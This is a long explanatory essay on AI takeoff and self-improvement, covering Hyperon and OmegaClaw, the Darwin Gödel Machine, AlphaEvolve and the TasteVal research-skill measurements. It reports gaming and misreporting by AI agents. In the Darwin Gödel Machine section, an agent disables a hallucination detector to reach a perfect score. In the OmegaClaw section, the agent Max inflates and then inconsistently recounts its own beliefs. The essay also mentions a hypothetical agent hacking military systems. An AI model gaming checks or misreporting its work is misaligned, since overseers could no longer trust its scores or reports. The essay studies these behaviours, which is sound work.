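Testing is a more practical standard than proof, and rolling back limits the damage from a bad change. But rolling back restores only the code, so it can't undo any emails the faulty version has sent or money it has spent. The system also has to detect the problem, which is difficult if the change has damaged the part that checks for faults.

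GOLEM's speed would depend on how many versions it has to test, how long each test takes, and how many tests it can run at once. If the optimiser needs to test 10,000 versions for an hour each, one machine will take more than a year, while 1,000 machines will take ten hours. But a change to how the system learns may show its value only after weeks of learning, and extra machines can't shorten that. Goertzel and colleagues called GOLEM a very simplified way to think about self-modifying AI, and they reported no tests of it in the 2023 paper.

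Hyperon's developers expected it to reach about human level before it changed its core algorithms. Until then, only its knowledge and habits of thought would change. After that, they thought new versions would "fairly rapidly" begin to design themselves. Under this plan, the ability to rewrite everything would do little to help Hyperon reach human level. It would matter only later, when an equally capable language model could presumably rewrite its own software too.

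### Why a careful system might have to wait

Goertzel also wanted to prevent a self-modifying AGI from losing its values, and his solution would affect how quickly it could change. His earlier "metagoal" framework gave the system an extra goal of ensuring that its deliberate changes to itself kept bringing it closer to its intended goals. This extra goal would rule out many useful changes that happened to disturb the system slightly.

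In July 2026, Goertzel proposed a less restrictive rule in *Goals That Grow Back*. He wanted each important value to be connected to enough memories and habits that the system could rebuild the value if it was damaged. A change could then move the system slightly away from its goals, as long as the system repaired that drift before the next change. Bigger changes would need longer recovery times.

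For example, suppose each change adds 10 units of drift and repairs remove half of the remaining drift every day. With one change a day, the drift just after each change levels off at 20 units, and with four it levels off at about 63. If the values are secure only up to 20 units of drift, the system can make just one such change a day, however many improvements it has ready.

This wouldn't necessarily prevent a hard takeoff. Repair is also computation, so a faster system might recover faster, and 365 large improvements a year could be enough. Goertzel wrote that experiments would follow soon. Until someone measures recovery times, nobody can say whether they would delay a takeoff by hours or years. Developers in a race would also have a reason to skip the wait. Goertzel argued in 2015 that an AGI free to create any successor would probably beat one that had to preserve its identity.

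### What Hyperon could do by 2026

In November 2025, the ASI Alliance, a group of organisations that includes SingularityNET, announced Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1 at the Web Summit in Lisbon. This early test version was a set of tools for building AGI, not yet an AGI itself. Goertzel described the framework as a place where developers and researchers could experiment with many approaches to AGI.

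Early versions of MeTTa were very slow. In November 2023, *Mettamorph speedup* (patham9, 2023) timed the interpreter, the program that runs MeTTa code, on a laptop. It took an average of 3.9 seconds to calculate the factorial of 30, which requires only about 30 multiplications. Some of that time may have been spent starting the program, but ordinary languages can do the calculation in a tiny fraction of a second.

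Patrick Hammer, a SingularityNET researcher, later released PeTTa, a version of MeTTa that uses the logic programming language Prolog. In *MeTTa language transpiler*, he reported that PeTTa was on average at least 500 times as fast as Hyperon's interpreter. At that rate, the factorial would take about 8 milliseconds. In 2026, Hyperon's developer forum still described the standard interpreter as a tool for experiments and prototypes.

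The developers have even higher hopes for MORK, which *About MORK (MORKL and MM2)* describes as an engine that processes large Atomspaces in a computer's main memory. TrueAGI's *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel* says MORK could speed up important uses "by thousands to millions of times". *A blazing fast hypergraph processing kernel for Hyperon* lists, as one of its goals, transforming an Atomspace of more than a billion Atoms without running out of memory or hanging for hours. Both the speedup and the billion-Atom capacity are targets rather than measured results.

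All these figures measure speed. Neither the 2023 paper nor Goertzel's 2026 posts give a score for a complete Hyperon system on a shared test of general ability, so comparing its intelligence with that of other systems is as hard as it was for OpenCog Classic.

### OmegaClaw and the case of Max Botnick

OmegaClaw is the first product of the Hyperon project that most people could easily chat with. It is an agent, meaning a language model in a scaffold, based on the open-source agent OpenClaw. Goertzel's *DeAI After Mythos* gives its earlier names as MeTTaClaw and HyperClaw, and describes it as like OpenClaw but with better security, reasoning and memory.

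Hammer wrote the first version in a couple of hundred lines of MeTTa. OmegaClaw stores long-term memories in an Atomspace and can reason about them with logic, including the logic of NARS. It uses an external language model. For example, the instructions in *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw* have users supply a key to a company's language-model service. SingularityNET's *OmegaClaw Core* describes the software as experimental.

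*Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, a 2026 post by Goertzel about an agent called Max Botnick, gives the most detailed account of an OmegaClaw agent changing itself. Hammer had asked Max to check its beliefs about itself, and Max recorded seven of them as honestly as it could. A colleague named Kevin then challenged them, and five turned out to be inflated.

Later, Goertzel gave Max a 30-page mathematical paper, written mostly by language models, about when honesty is the best policy for an intelligent system. Max objected that the argument assumed a system could detect its own dishonesty, and gave Max's seven beliefs as a counterexample. Goertzel agreed and had the paper revised to require regular checks for contradictions, whether or not the agent suspected a problem.

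A few days later, Goertzel asked whether Max could make such changes to its own code. Max replied that it had built substantial parts of a checking system but that they weren't running in its main loop, and it called the scheduler for those checks "validated but dormant". The conversation therefore shows only that Max had written new code and reported testing it, although the post's subtitle says that the agent reprogrammed itself. Max also gave inconsistent accounts of its own past. It first said that Kevin's challenge had exposed five inflated beliefs, and later that Kevin had caught two, so it can't yet reliably judge whether it has improved.

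The episode also doesn't show how much Hyperon contributed. Language models can read a paper, find a hidden assumption and write code without an Atomspace. The memory of the earlier test did matter, but other agents have long-term memory too. Goertzel's impression was that OmegaClaw agents had more of a "there there" than ordinary chatbots. He could test this by giving the same language model the same tasks with and without the Hyperon parts.

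Goertzel said that Max was far from complete. It didn't yet have sophisticated control of its reasoning, a creative way to form new concepts, or a trained connection between the language model's internal activity and the Atomspace. Geisweiller's work on learning from past inferences was meant to provide the control of reasoning.

### A different route, through agents that write code

In the summer of 2026, Goertzel, in *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, proposed a route that doesn't wait for human-level AGI. A "hive" of OmegaClaw agents would add new abilities to itself, one at a time:

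1. Measure the hive on a wide range of tests.
2. Choose one mechanism from a research paper, such as a new way of reasoning or controlling attention. The agents write the code and connect it to the rest of the system.
3. Compare the new hive with the old one under the same conditions, and adjust the mechanism until it stops getting better.
4. Keep it, set it aside or reject it, then go on to the next one.

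People would choose the general direction and help when the agents got stuck. Many hives could try different mechanisms in parallel and borrow the ones that worked. Each useful addition should make the hive better at adding the next, the same kind of feedback loop as in the 2023 paper. But here the language models inside the agents would do most of this work by writing ordinary software. This is close to Drexler's picture of automated AI research, with a list of OpenCog's ideas as the research programme.

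Goertzel wrote that the feedback was a hypothesis whose truth "remains to be demonstrated". The agents' code might be too unreliable, the mechanisms might not work well together, or the tests might be too expensive or too easy to cheat. He also said his team didn't yet have the set of tests needed for the first step. Without it, the agents could keep changing the system with no measure of whether it was improving.

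The tests he planned are sensible, though. They would include mazes, software repair, mathematical proofs and a virtual science laboratory. The team would generate fresh problems after freezing an agent's code, so it couldn't prepare for them. It would also run deliberately bad agents to check the scoring. For example, a hive that sent ten times as many messages but produced the same result should score worse. Such checks might have caught the Eurisko rule that raised its own worth by getting itself credited with other rules' discoveries.

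Goertzel also planned to measure cognitive synergy directly, in the kind of experiment OpenCog had needed for more than a decade. For three mechanisms, the team would compare eight versions of the system: one with none of them, three with one each, three with two each, and one with all three. Synergy would be present if combining the mechanisms helped more than expected from their separate gains.

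Testing every combination of 20 mechanisms would take more than a million versions of the system. That could be a problem, because Goertzel suspected that 20 mechanisms together might do far better than any 19 of them. The team could instead remove one mechanism at a time from the full set, which would take only 21 versions, but it would have to build all 20 mechanisms first. In the meantime, Goertzel expected each good mechanism to improve at least some of the scores by itself. He had earlier thought that testing individual parts would reveal little, and this change makes the project's approach easier to prove wrong.

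### From a few years to a few months

In October 2023, Goertzel and colleagues acknowledged that their pre-alpha systems lacked many of the abilities of an ordinary one-year-old child. Four months later, Afifi-Sabet reported, Goertzel told a conference in Panama that human-level AGI was plausible within three to eight years. The two statements are compatible, but the first gives little reason to expect that Hyperon would be the system to reach human-level AGI.

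At the same conference, Goertzel explained why he still expected radically superhuman AGI within a few years of human-level AGI. He argued that once an AGI could examine its own mind and do science and engineering as well as people, it should be able to build a smarter AGI, which could build one smarter still. He acknowledged that the AGI might choose to slow itself down.

By the time of his debate with Shapira in 2026, he expected a massive increase in capability within six to 12 months of human level. He gave several reasons:

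- An AGI could rewrite its software to use its existing hardware 10 to 100 times as efficiently.
- Over the next year or two, fairly small changes to chip factories might produce chips that were another 100 times better for AGI.
- Later, the AGI might invent entirely new hardware.

He said the first stage would take months rather than a week only because the AGI might be cautious about changing itself, as he would be about upgrading his own brain. The shorter forecast therefore relies on a guess about the AGI's personality and on no arms race forcing the AGI to hurry.

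The forecast is also less extreme than "six to 12 months" suggests. In the same answer, Goertzel expected the AGI to be "significantly superhuman" at the end of that period and "way superhuman" after another one or two years. If only "way superhuman" counts as superintelligence, the rise would take 18 months to three years. That is still a semi-hard takeoff, much like the one he described in 2014, although he added that it could happen faster.

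His estimate for software is plausible but doesn't obviously lead to superintelligence. A 100-fold gain in efficiency is between six and seven doublings, and Forethought estimates that even ten doublings amount to only about one jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Goertzel's evidence was that Linux, the operating system on most AI servers, is far from perfectly efficient, but most of the computing in large AI systems happens in specialised code that engineers have already worked hard to speed up. Young software such as MeTTa has more room for improvement. PeTTa's 500-fold speedup was bigger than the gain Goertzel predicted for a human-level AGI, but running the same programs faster doesn't by itself produce better ideas.

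Steven Novella (2024) criticised the Panama forecast in *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* a few days after Goertzel made it. Novella, a science writer who described himself as a non-expert on AI, thought combining many specialised systems was viable because it is roughly how the brain works. But he saw no evidence that connecting about 20 of them would produce general intelligence, and thought the result might just be "a bunch of narrow AIs working in parallel". Goertzel planned to compare different combinations, which could answer this objection, but he had no results from this in 2024.

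Novella also doubted that an AGI could become superintelligent just by writing better code, since it would need hardware and training data too. Goertzel answered in 2026 that it could first use its existing hardware much better, then improve the chip factories. This answers part of the objection, but the gains from existing chips would eventually run out, and chip factories take time to change. Goertzel also says little about where the AGI would get new data, beyond what it could learn from its own experiments.

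### How Hyperon scores on the five requirements

| Requirement for a hard takeoff | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| It can read and change its own design | Mostly met | MeTTa programs can rewrite one another, but some core functions and all neural networks are outside their reach |
| It can tell whether a change is an improvement | Not yet met | In summer 2026, the planned tests were still a design |
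| It is good at AI design | Depends on others | OmegaClaw gets most of its programming skill from a language model that it didn't create |
| Its gains don't shrink faster than its ability grows | Unknown | Goertzel has proposed a feedback loop but published no measurements of one |
| Its tests and hardware are cheap and quick enough | Partly met | Developers can swap one part without retraining the rest, but tests of long-term learning would be slow |

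Hyperon does best on the first requirement and is also well suited to quick changes. Training a new language model takes months, while an OmegaClaw agent could add a new reasoning method as soon as the code was ready.

The third requirement is the biggest problem for the idea that Hyperon itself could take off. The language model is OmegaClaw's most capable part, and the one a MeTTa program can't rewrite. If the agents improve everything around the model, they may soon reach the limit of what it can do. They could switch to a better model when another company releases one, but so could everyone else. To get far ahead on its own, Hyperon would need its memory and logic to find improvements that the same language model would miss without them.

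## 2025 to 2026: Language-model systems start doing AI research

OmegaClaw gets its programming skill from a language model. By 2025, such models could write software well enough to improve AI systems, though they had no Atomspace or other special design for self-improvement. Few takeoff theorists had in mind a system that can't read its own weights and is first trained to predict text, not to redesign itself. Goertzel told Shapira in their 2026 debate that nobody had foreseen the pattern in which AI was reaching human-level abilities. Drexler, who expected AI to automate AI research one task at a time, probably came closest.

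Language models now help to improve AI at three levels:

- **The scaffold.** An agent rewrites the software around its model, while the model stays the same.
- **The code and chips.** A system speeds up the programs and hardware that models run on.
- **The next model.** Models do some of the research that produces their successors.

An agent can change its scaffold in hours. A new model takes months to develop but can be far more capable than the old one.

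### Agents that edit their own scaffolds

Eurisko's changes to its own control code always caused bugs. A language model trained on a vast amount of human code is much better at guessing which changes will work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody had a feasible way to build a self-rewriting system like the Gödel machine until such models arrived.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They began with one simple coding agent, which consisted of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tool for running commands, and a tool for viewing and overwriting whole files. The system then repeated this cycle 80 times:

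1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. Agents with high scores and few offspring have the best chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature for itself.
3. It adds the feature to its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The new agent takes a programming test. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

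The archive matters because a change that initially lowers an agent's score may make a later improvement possible. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their parents, but the system still built better versions from them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system on SWE-bench, which consists of real problems in Python projects, and Polyglot, which has tasks in several programming languages. They also ran the best SWE-bench scaffold with two models that the system hadn't used while evolving that scaffold.

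| Test | Original agent | Best evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| SWE-bench, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The agents came up with sensible but ordinary improvements. They learned to view and replace a few lines instead of a whole file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. The original agent was deliberately basic, so some of the gain came from removing limitations that a human programmer would also have removed.

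Unlike proofs, tests are also subject to random error. To save money, Zhang and colleagues scored most SWE-bench agents on no more than 60 tasks. An agent that can solve 40% of such tasks would often score anywhere from 34% to 46%, so the system couldn't reliably tell whether one small change had helped. The system could tolerate these errors because it kept nearly every working agent. The overall rise from 20% to 50% is much too large to be luck.

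The most relevant result for a takeoff comes from a second version of the experiment, in which the original agent made all the changes and so never became better at making them. The agents it produced improved at first, but progress soon tapered off and the full system overtook them. AERA and OpenCog had no comparable evidence that improving the agent that makes the changes helps. However, the full system improving for longer doesn't mean it improved at an increasing rate, and 80 rounds can't show whether it would have sped up.

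The system's designers assumed that agents that do better on programming tests are also better at improving agents. This is plausible, but gains on one programming test carried over unevenly to another. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent scored only 24.5% on SWE-bench, less than five points above the original agent.

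One failure in an experiment by Zhang and colleagues resembled the Eurisko rule that was credited with other rules' discoveries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out an imaginary tool call, with imaginary results, instead of using the tool, and the researchers asked their system to fix this. Their software inserted special markers whenever the agent really used a tool, and they checked whether the model imitated those markers in ordinary text. One agent reached a perfect score after only two modifications by deleting the code that inserted the markers. The imaginary tool calls continued, but the detector could no longer find them. Another agent actually reduced the imaginary calls and scored 1.67 out of 2, so a search that kept only the highest scorer would have chosen the agent that disabled the detector. The researchers had already hidden the scoring code from the agents, and found that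 cheating was more common when the agents could see it.

The main limit on the Darwin Gödel Machine is its frozen language model. The agents could improve how they used Claude 3.5 Sonnet but could not make it more intelligent. Zhang and colleagues suggested that a later version could rewrite the code that trains the model, but this would need far more computing power. They also kept the rules fixed for choosing parent agents and maintaining the archive.

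Newer systems relax some of these limits. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the performance of whole lineages of agents rather than single agents, and Live-SWE-Agent writes new tools for itself while it works on a task. Another system, Hyperagents, can edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*.

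### Improving the code and chips that models run on

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than itself. It resembles OpenCog's MOSES in that it evolves code, but a language model proposes the changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) and *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describe how it works:

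1. A person supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores solutions.
2. AlphaEvolve picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes changed versions of them.
4. The evaluator runs and scores each new version.
5. AlphaEvolve keeps the best correct programs, along with enough variety to avoid getting stuck, and repeats the process.

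Google DeepMind reported several gains in its own AI infrastructure:

- A new scheduling rule for data centres recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power.
- AlphaEvolve made one matrix calculation used in training the Gemini language models 23% faster, which cut their training time by 1%.
- It sped up FlashAttention, a widely used piece of language-model code, by up to 32.5%.
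- It found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for one of Google's AI chips, known as TPUs.

Gemini models write AlphaEvolve's code, so faster Gemini training could help produce a better AlphaEvolve. But this feedback loop is weak. A 23% speedup to one calculation saved only 1% of Gemini's training time because that calculation took up only about a twentieth of it. Google would need 69 savings of that size to halve the training time, and engineers usually find the biggest ones first. The savings are worth a lot of money at Google's scale, but making the next AI cheaper to train doesn't necessarily make it more intelligent.

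AlphaEvolve also needs a great deal of human help. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using it for mathematics, found that they spent many months working out what to ask for. They often discovered hidden constraints only after seeing the first results. AlphaEvolve also depends on its evaluator, since it can improve only what a program can score.

Other developers quickly reproduced the basic method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. Hanson would have expected this copying, which suggests that the search method alone wouldn't give one company a lasting lead.

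### Models that choose the experiments

The Darwin Gödel Machine and AlphaEvolve both try many changes and keep the ones that work. This takes a lot of computing power when each test requires training a model. A good researcher uses less by choosing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill in 20 language models and 24 human experts who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia. It used eight new AI research tasks, including choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. In every run, the person or model being tested described experiments in words and the same coding agent carried them out, so programming skill did not affect the comparison. Each run could use one H100, a powerful AI chip, for up to 40 hours.

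The score is a compute multiplier. If the best expert reaches a result after 20 hours of chip time and a model reaches it after 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3 against the best expert attempt on each task. Its runs cost an average of $282, while the experts' runs cost $9,123 each, mostly in salaries.

The margin is uncertain because there were only eight tasks, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The trend is clearer. GPT-4, from 2023, had a multiplier of 0.03. The leading models' multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every three months after that.

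However, a model can reach the experts' result sooner without eventually getting a much better one. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored computing time and compared only the final results, the models' scores relative to the experts doubled every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Better final results probably matter more for a takeoff, because a researcher who only gets faster at finding the same improvements will eventually run out of them, like Yampolskiy's program that kept speeding itself up.

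To look for original ideas, Jaffe and Sherburn also had a language model classify 540 submissions from the tested models by how much they borrowed from existing work. None contained a major component that was new to the literature, and neither did about 1,600 other experiments from the most successful runs. The human experts didn't invent anything by this standard either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known methods, 20% tuned an existing one and 8% changed a known component. The tasks may have been too short for invention, or most useful AI research may not need it.

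The experts were more careful to rule out chance. The best of them first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real. Skipping this check could cause trouble in a self-improvement loop, because a system that accepts lucky results will build later work on changes that did nothing.

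Real research also rarely comes with a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the model because the human experts had been able to see their scores. Still, a drop of about half is a reason to be cautious about applying the main result directly to a company's hardest problems.

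TasteVal gave every researcher a problem to solve, so it didn't measure the ability to choose one. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, came closer to testing this with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers picked the proposal marked as better about 77% of the time, while Claude Fable 5 picked it 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The test measures agreement with experts rather than whether a proposal would have worked, but the result suggests that models are worse at judging research ideas than at running experiments.

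When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into AI Futures' forecasting model, the estimated chance that better research judgement alone would produce ever-faster progress rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They called this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the three-month trend continues and that untested skills, such as choosing problems, improve just as fast.

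In a second calculation, progress in algorithms would sustain itself under most of the assumptions considered if AI directed all the experiments and companies spent nothing on human researchers. If a third of the research budget still went to people, progress would sustain itself under far fewer of those assumptions, and under none of them if experiments also took more than about 30% of the budget.

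### Better algorithms, and who finds them

TasteVal measured models on small tasks, so the companies' own results are a useful check. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that better algorithms had been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote at almost the same time that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including some that were then the most capable, according to a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). An H100 performs perhaps 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so 30,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months.

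backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, saw this as bad news for plans to control AI by monitoring the largest computer clusters. A reader replied that McCandlish's figure covered only "most" of the models, and that the biggest might have needed more.

If software drives most progress, AI that improves software could speed it up considerably, even without new chips. But we can't tell from Kaplan's account how much of the work AI did. Finding a better algorithm also takes many experiments, which use compute beyond that of a model's final training run. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

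Progress seems to have sped up. Researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined OpenAI's data on how well its models predict unseen code after pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Larger training runs, better data and help from AI could all have contributed, and the curve alone isn't enough to tell how much each did.

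The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024 onwards), gave a reason to doubt that AI assistance explains a similar speedup at Anthropic in late 2025. The pace of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused this. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method a year later.

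This second stage of training can make a model much more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. GPT-4o scored 127 on a general measure of capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist expects AI to contribute to a burst of new discoveries in training algorithms as early as 2027.

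Better data seems to have mattered more than changes to the network. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, paired public training datasets with model designs from different years between 2019 and 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, while newer designs and training settings made it 3.7 times as efficient. Their models were tiny by 2026 standards, so the ratio may differ for the largest ones. But if it holds even roughly, a model could greatly improve its successor by selecting and cleaning text, without inventing a new architecture.

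### Is a language-model agent a cognitive architecture?

An agent such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has more parts than its language model. It has tools, files in which it can keep notes, and a loop that feeds the result of each action back to the model. Most functions of an OpenCog mind have a counterpart in such an agent:

| Function | OpenCog | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
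| Knowing facts | Atoms with truth values | Mostly the network's weights, plus documents it can look up |
| Remembering events | Atoms and simulations | The current conversation and saved notes |
| Learning skills | MOSES evolves programs | Mostly training, plus scripts the agent writes and saves |
| Directing attention | ECAN | The network, within the text the scaffold gives it |
| Choosing actions | Statements that link contexts, procedures and goals | The network picks the next step in a simple loop |

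A language-model agent is therefore a cognitive architecture by the broad definition, but the network has the main role in every row of the table except the one on remembering events.

In his debate with Shapira, Goertzel used Claude Code as an example of how AI could threaten humanity without being superintelligent. He suggested that if someone connected its next version to the US military's computers, it might hack its way to control of the weapons. In this example, the danger depends as much on the agent's connections to other systems as on the intelligence of its model. But Goertzel also listed poor memory and the inability to keep learning among language models' main weaknesses. Saved notes help with memory, but they don't change the model's weights.

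The opposing view is that a system's performance comes almost entirely from the trained network and the scaffold matters little. TasteVal offers some evidence for this. With the same scaffold, replacing Claude Opus 4.5 with Opus 5.0 raised the multiplier on four tasks from 0.14 to 1.12, a factor of eight. Changing the scaffold made much less difference. Claude Opus 4.8 did about equally well whether it worked through a separate coding agent or did everything itself. A scaffold that forced Opus 5.0 to think longer between experiments made it 1.38 times as efficient, but that gain could have been due to chance.

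Other results show that a scaffold can greatly affect a model's performance. The Darwin Gödel Machine's best scaffold tripled Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench. On ARC-AGI-3, a test where agents have to work out the rules of unfamiliar environments, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its earlier reasoning from one request to the next.

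One of the two large gains came from fixing clumsy file editing, and the other from fixing lost reasoning. A bad scaffold can waste much of a model's ability, but once the scaffold is good enough, a better model usually helps more than further work on the scaffold. Zhang and colleagues noted that newer models already need simpler scaffolds on programming tests. They expected tools, external memory and parallel work to remain useful for harder tasks, because a network can't absorb these into its weights.

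This success gives OpenCog only limited support. It confirms that a learning system should have memory, tools and control around it. It doesn't support cognitive synergy, because in a language-model agent one very strong method does most of the reasoning, and the rest of the architecture mainly provides memory and ways to act.

### Has AI reached the human-level starting point?

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there". AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over the decades. Goertzel leads the society, so it isn't a neutral observer of rival approaches to AGI, but the paper's method was reasonable. The paper pointed out that neither man had defined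 AGI and that researchers don't agree on any one test for it.

Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of ARC-AGI-3's levels. It scored 97.6% on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored lower on practical work, with 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores don't show that Astra was below human level, since many people would also fail such tasks.

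Astra had no direct results on some proposed tests of AGI. The society's list includes the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and the employment test, in which it has to do ordinary human jobs. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence of general intelligence. The organisation behind ARC-AGI-3 warned that even a perfect score on that benchmark wouldn't prove a system was an AGI.

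The society warned against combining the abilities of separate systems. Around the same time, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, while Astra formalised and checked it. The society's warning is fair when judging what Astra can do alone, but it matters less for a takeoff, because a company can use its strongest internal models for research whether or not it later releases them. 机器之心 counted three unreleased Anthropic models on Kaplan's charts, the newest considerably more capable than the best public one.

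It is therefore too early to say that AI can do the full range of human intellectual work, but a takeoff may not need that. Loosemore and Goertzel wrote that an intelligence explosion would begin when a qualified AGI started work at an AGI laboratory. Language models can now do part of that job. They can write the code and, on small problems with clear scores, choose experiments better than experts. There is much less evidence that they can choose the right problems or run a large research programme without people.

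### How the three kinds of system score

| Requirement for a hard takeoff | Scaffold editing: Darwin Gödel Machine | Code and chips: AlphaEvolve | Research on the next model: leading models in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It can read and change its own design | Partly met: it can't change its model | Partly met: it changes programs that people select | Mostly met: models can work on their successors' code and data |
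| It can tell whether a change is an improvement | Partly met: its tests were noisy and one agent cheated | Mostly met when a program can score the result | Partly met: models do worse without a clear score |
| It is good at AI design | Partly met: its frozen model sets the limit | Met only for narrow problems | Partly met: strong at experiments, weaker at judging ideas |
| Its gains don't shrink faster than its ability grows | Unknown: it was still improving after a fixed improver had tapered off | Probably not met alone: savings in training were small | Unknown: the answer depends on how much people still do |
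| Its tests and hardware are cheap and quick enough | Mostly met: a new agent about every four hours | Met for code, but new chips take years | Partly met: small tests take days and a new model takes months |

Research on the next model looks like the most plausible route to a hard takeoff, since it can raise the limit that stops the other two. A company could also combine all three, using agents with better scaffolds to find training methods and AlphaEvolve to make training cheaper. Hyperon can change its own parts more directly than any of these systems, but it has shown far less skill at deciding what to change.

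The second requirement may become harder to meet as the models improve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If people can no longer write difficult enough tests, the models will have to help write them, which gives the models another way to influence their own scores.

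People may also slow the process deliberately. Kaplan wrote that, because it is uncertain whether AI systems have the right goals, "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". Such oversight would take time, so it would limit the pace of progress just as experiments that can't be sped up would. A company that skipped it could move faster, but would have to trust the models' own reports of whether they had improved.

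## 2025 to 2026: Would a new architecture take off faster than language models?

Language models can already help build their successors, but they need enormous training runs and months between one generation and the next. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety at the Astera Institute, thinks language models will never become superintelligent. In 2025 he argued that superintelligence would come from a kind of AI that nobody had invented yet, and that it could go from unimpressive to superintelligent within two years on very little hardware. If he is right, the pace of progress in language models is a poor guide to how fast a takeoff would be.

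### Byrnes's case for a sudden jump

Byrnes has a "brain-like" design in mind. In *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Shapira says it is based on actor-critic reinforcement learning. In this method, one part of the system (the actor) chooses what to do, and another (the critic) predicts how well things will go. When things go better or worse than predicted, the system adjusts both parts.

The argument has five steps:

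1. The brain proves that a very powerful general learning method exists. Its outer layer, the cortex, has about 100 million similar units, which Byrnes thinks all run roughly the same algorithm. People invented farming, science and rockets without any change to this design.
2. The algorithm must be fairly simple, because the instructions for building a brain fit into the human genome.
3. Language models don't have this algorithm. They get most of their ability from imitating human text, which works quickly but becomes much less useful near the limits of human knowledge.
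4. A brain-like system can't borrow human ability in this way. It has to work its way up from nothing, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it will look unimpressive until its developers have the method almost right.
5. Once it can reach human level, it can easily go further. Developers can make it bigger, run it faster, copy it and let the copies share what they learn.

Because of the fourth step, Byrnes doesn't expect a long series of useful weaker versions. A poor imitation of a good writer is still useful, so language models had customers early on. A half-working brain-like system would only be good for toy demonstrations, and its developers would have to compete for funding with language models that could already do far more. Byrnes also thinks any flaw serious enough to keep such a system from superintelligence would keep it from original intellectual work too. If so, the first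 version that impressed anyone would have almost nothing left to fix before it reached superintelligence.

He guessed that getting from that version to superintelligence would take between zero and 30 person-years of research. By his account, *AI 2027*, a forecast based on language models, puts the same step at millions of person-years. He also guessed that one gaming graphics card would be enough to run, and even train, a human-level system. In that case, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build one.

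This takeoff doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, because the system would be so easy to improve that ordinary human effort would be enough. Bostrom calls this low recalcitrance. AIs doing research might speed up the last part, but Byrnes thought the system would already be close to superintelligence by the time it was good at AI research.

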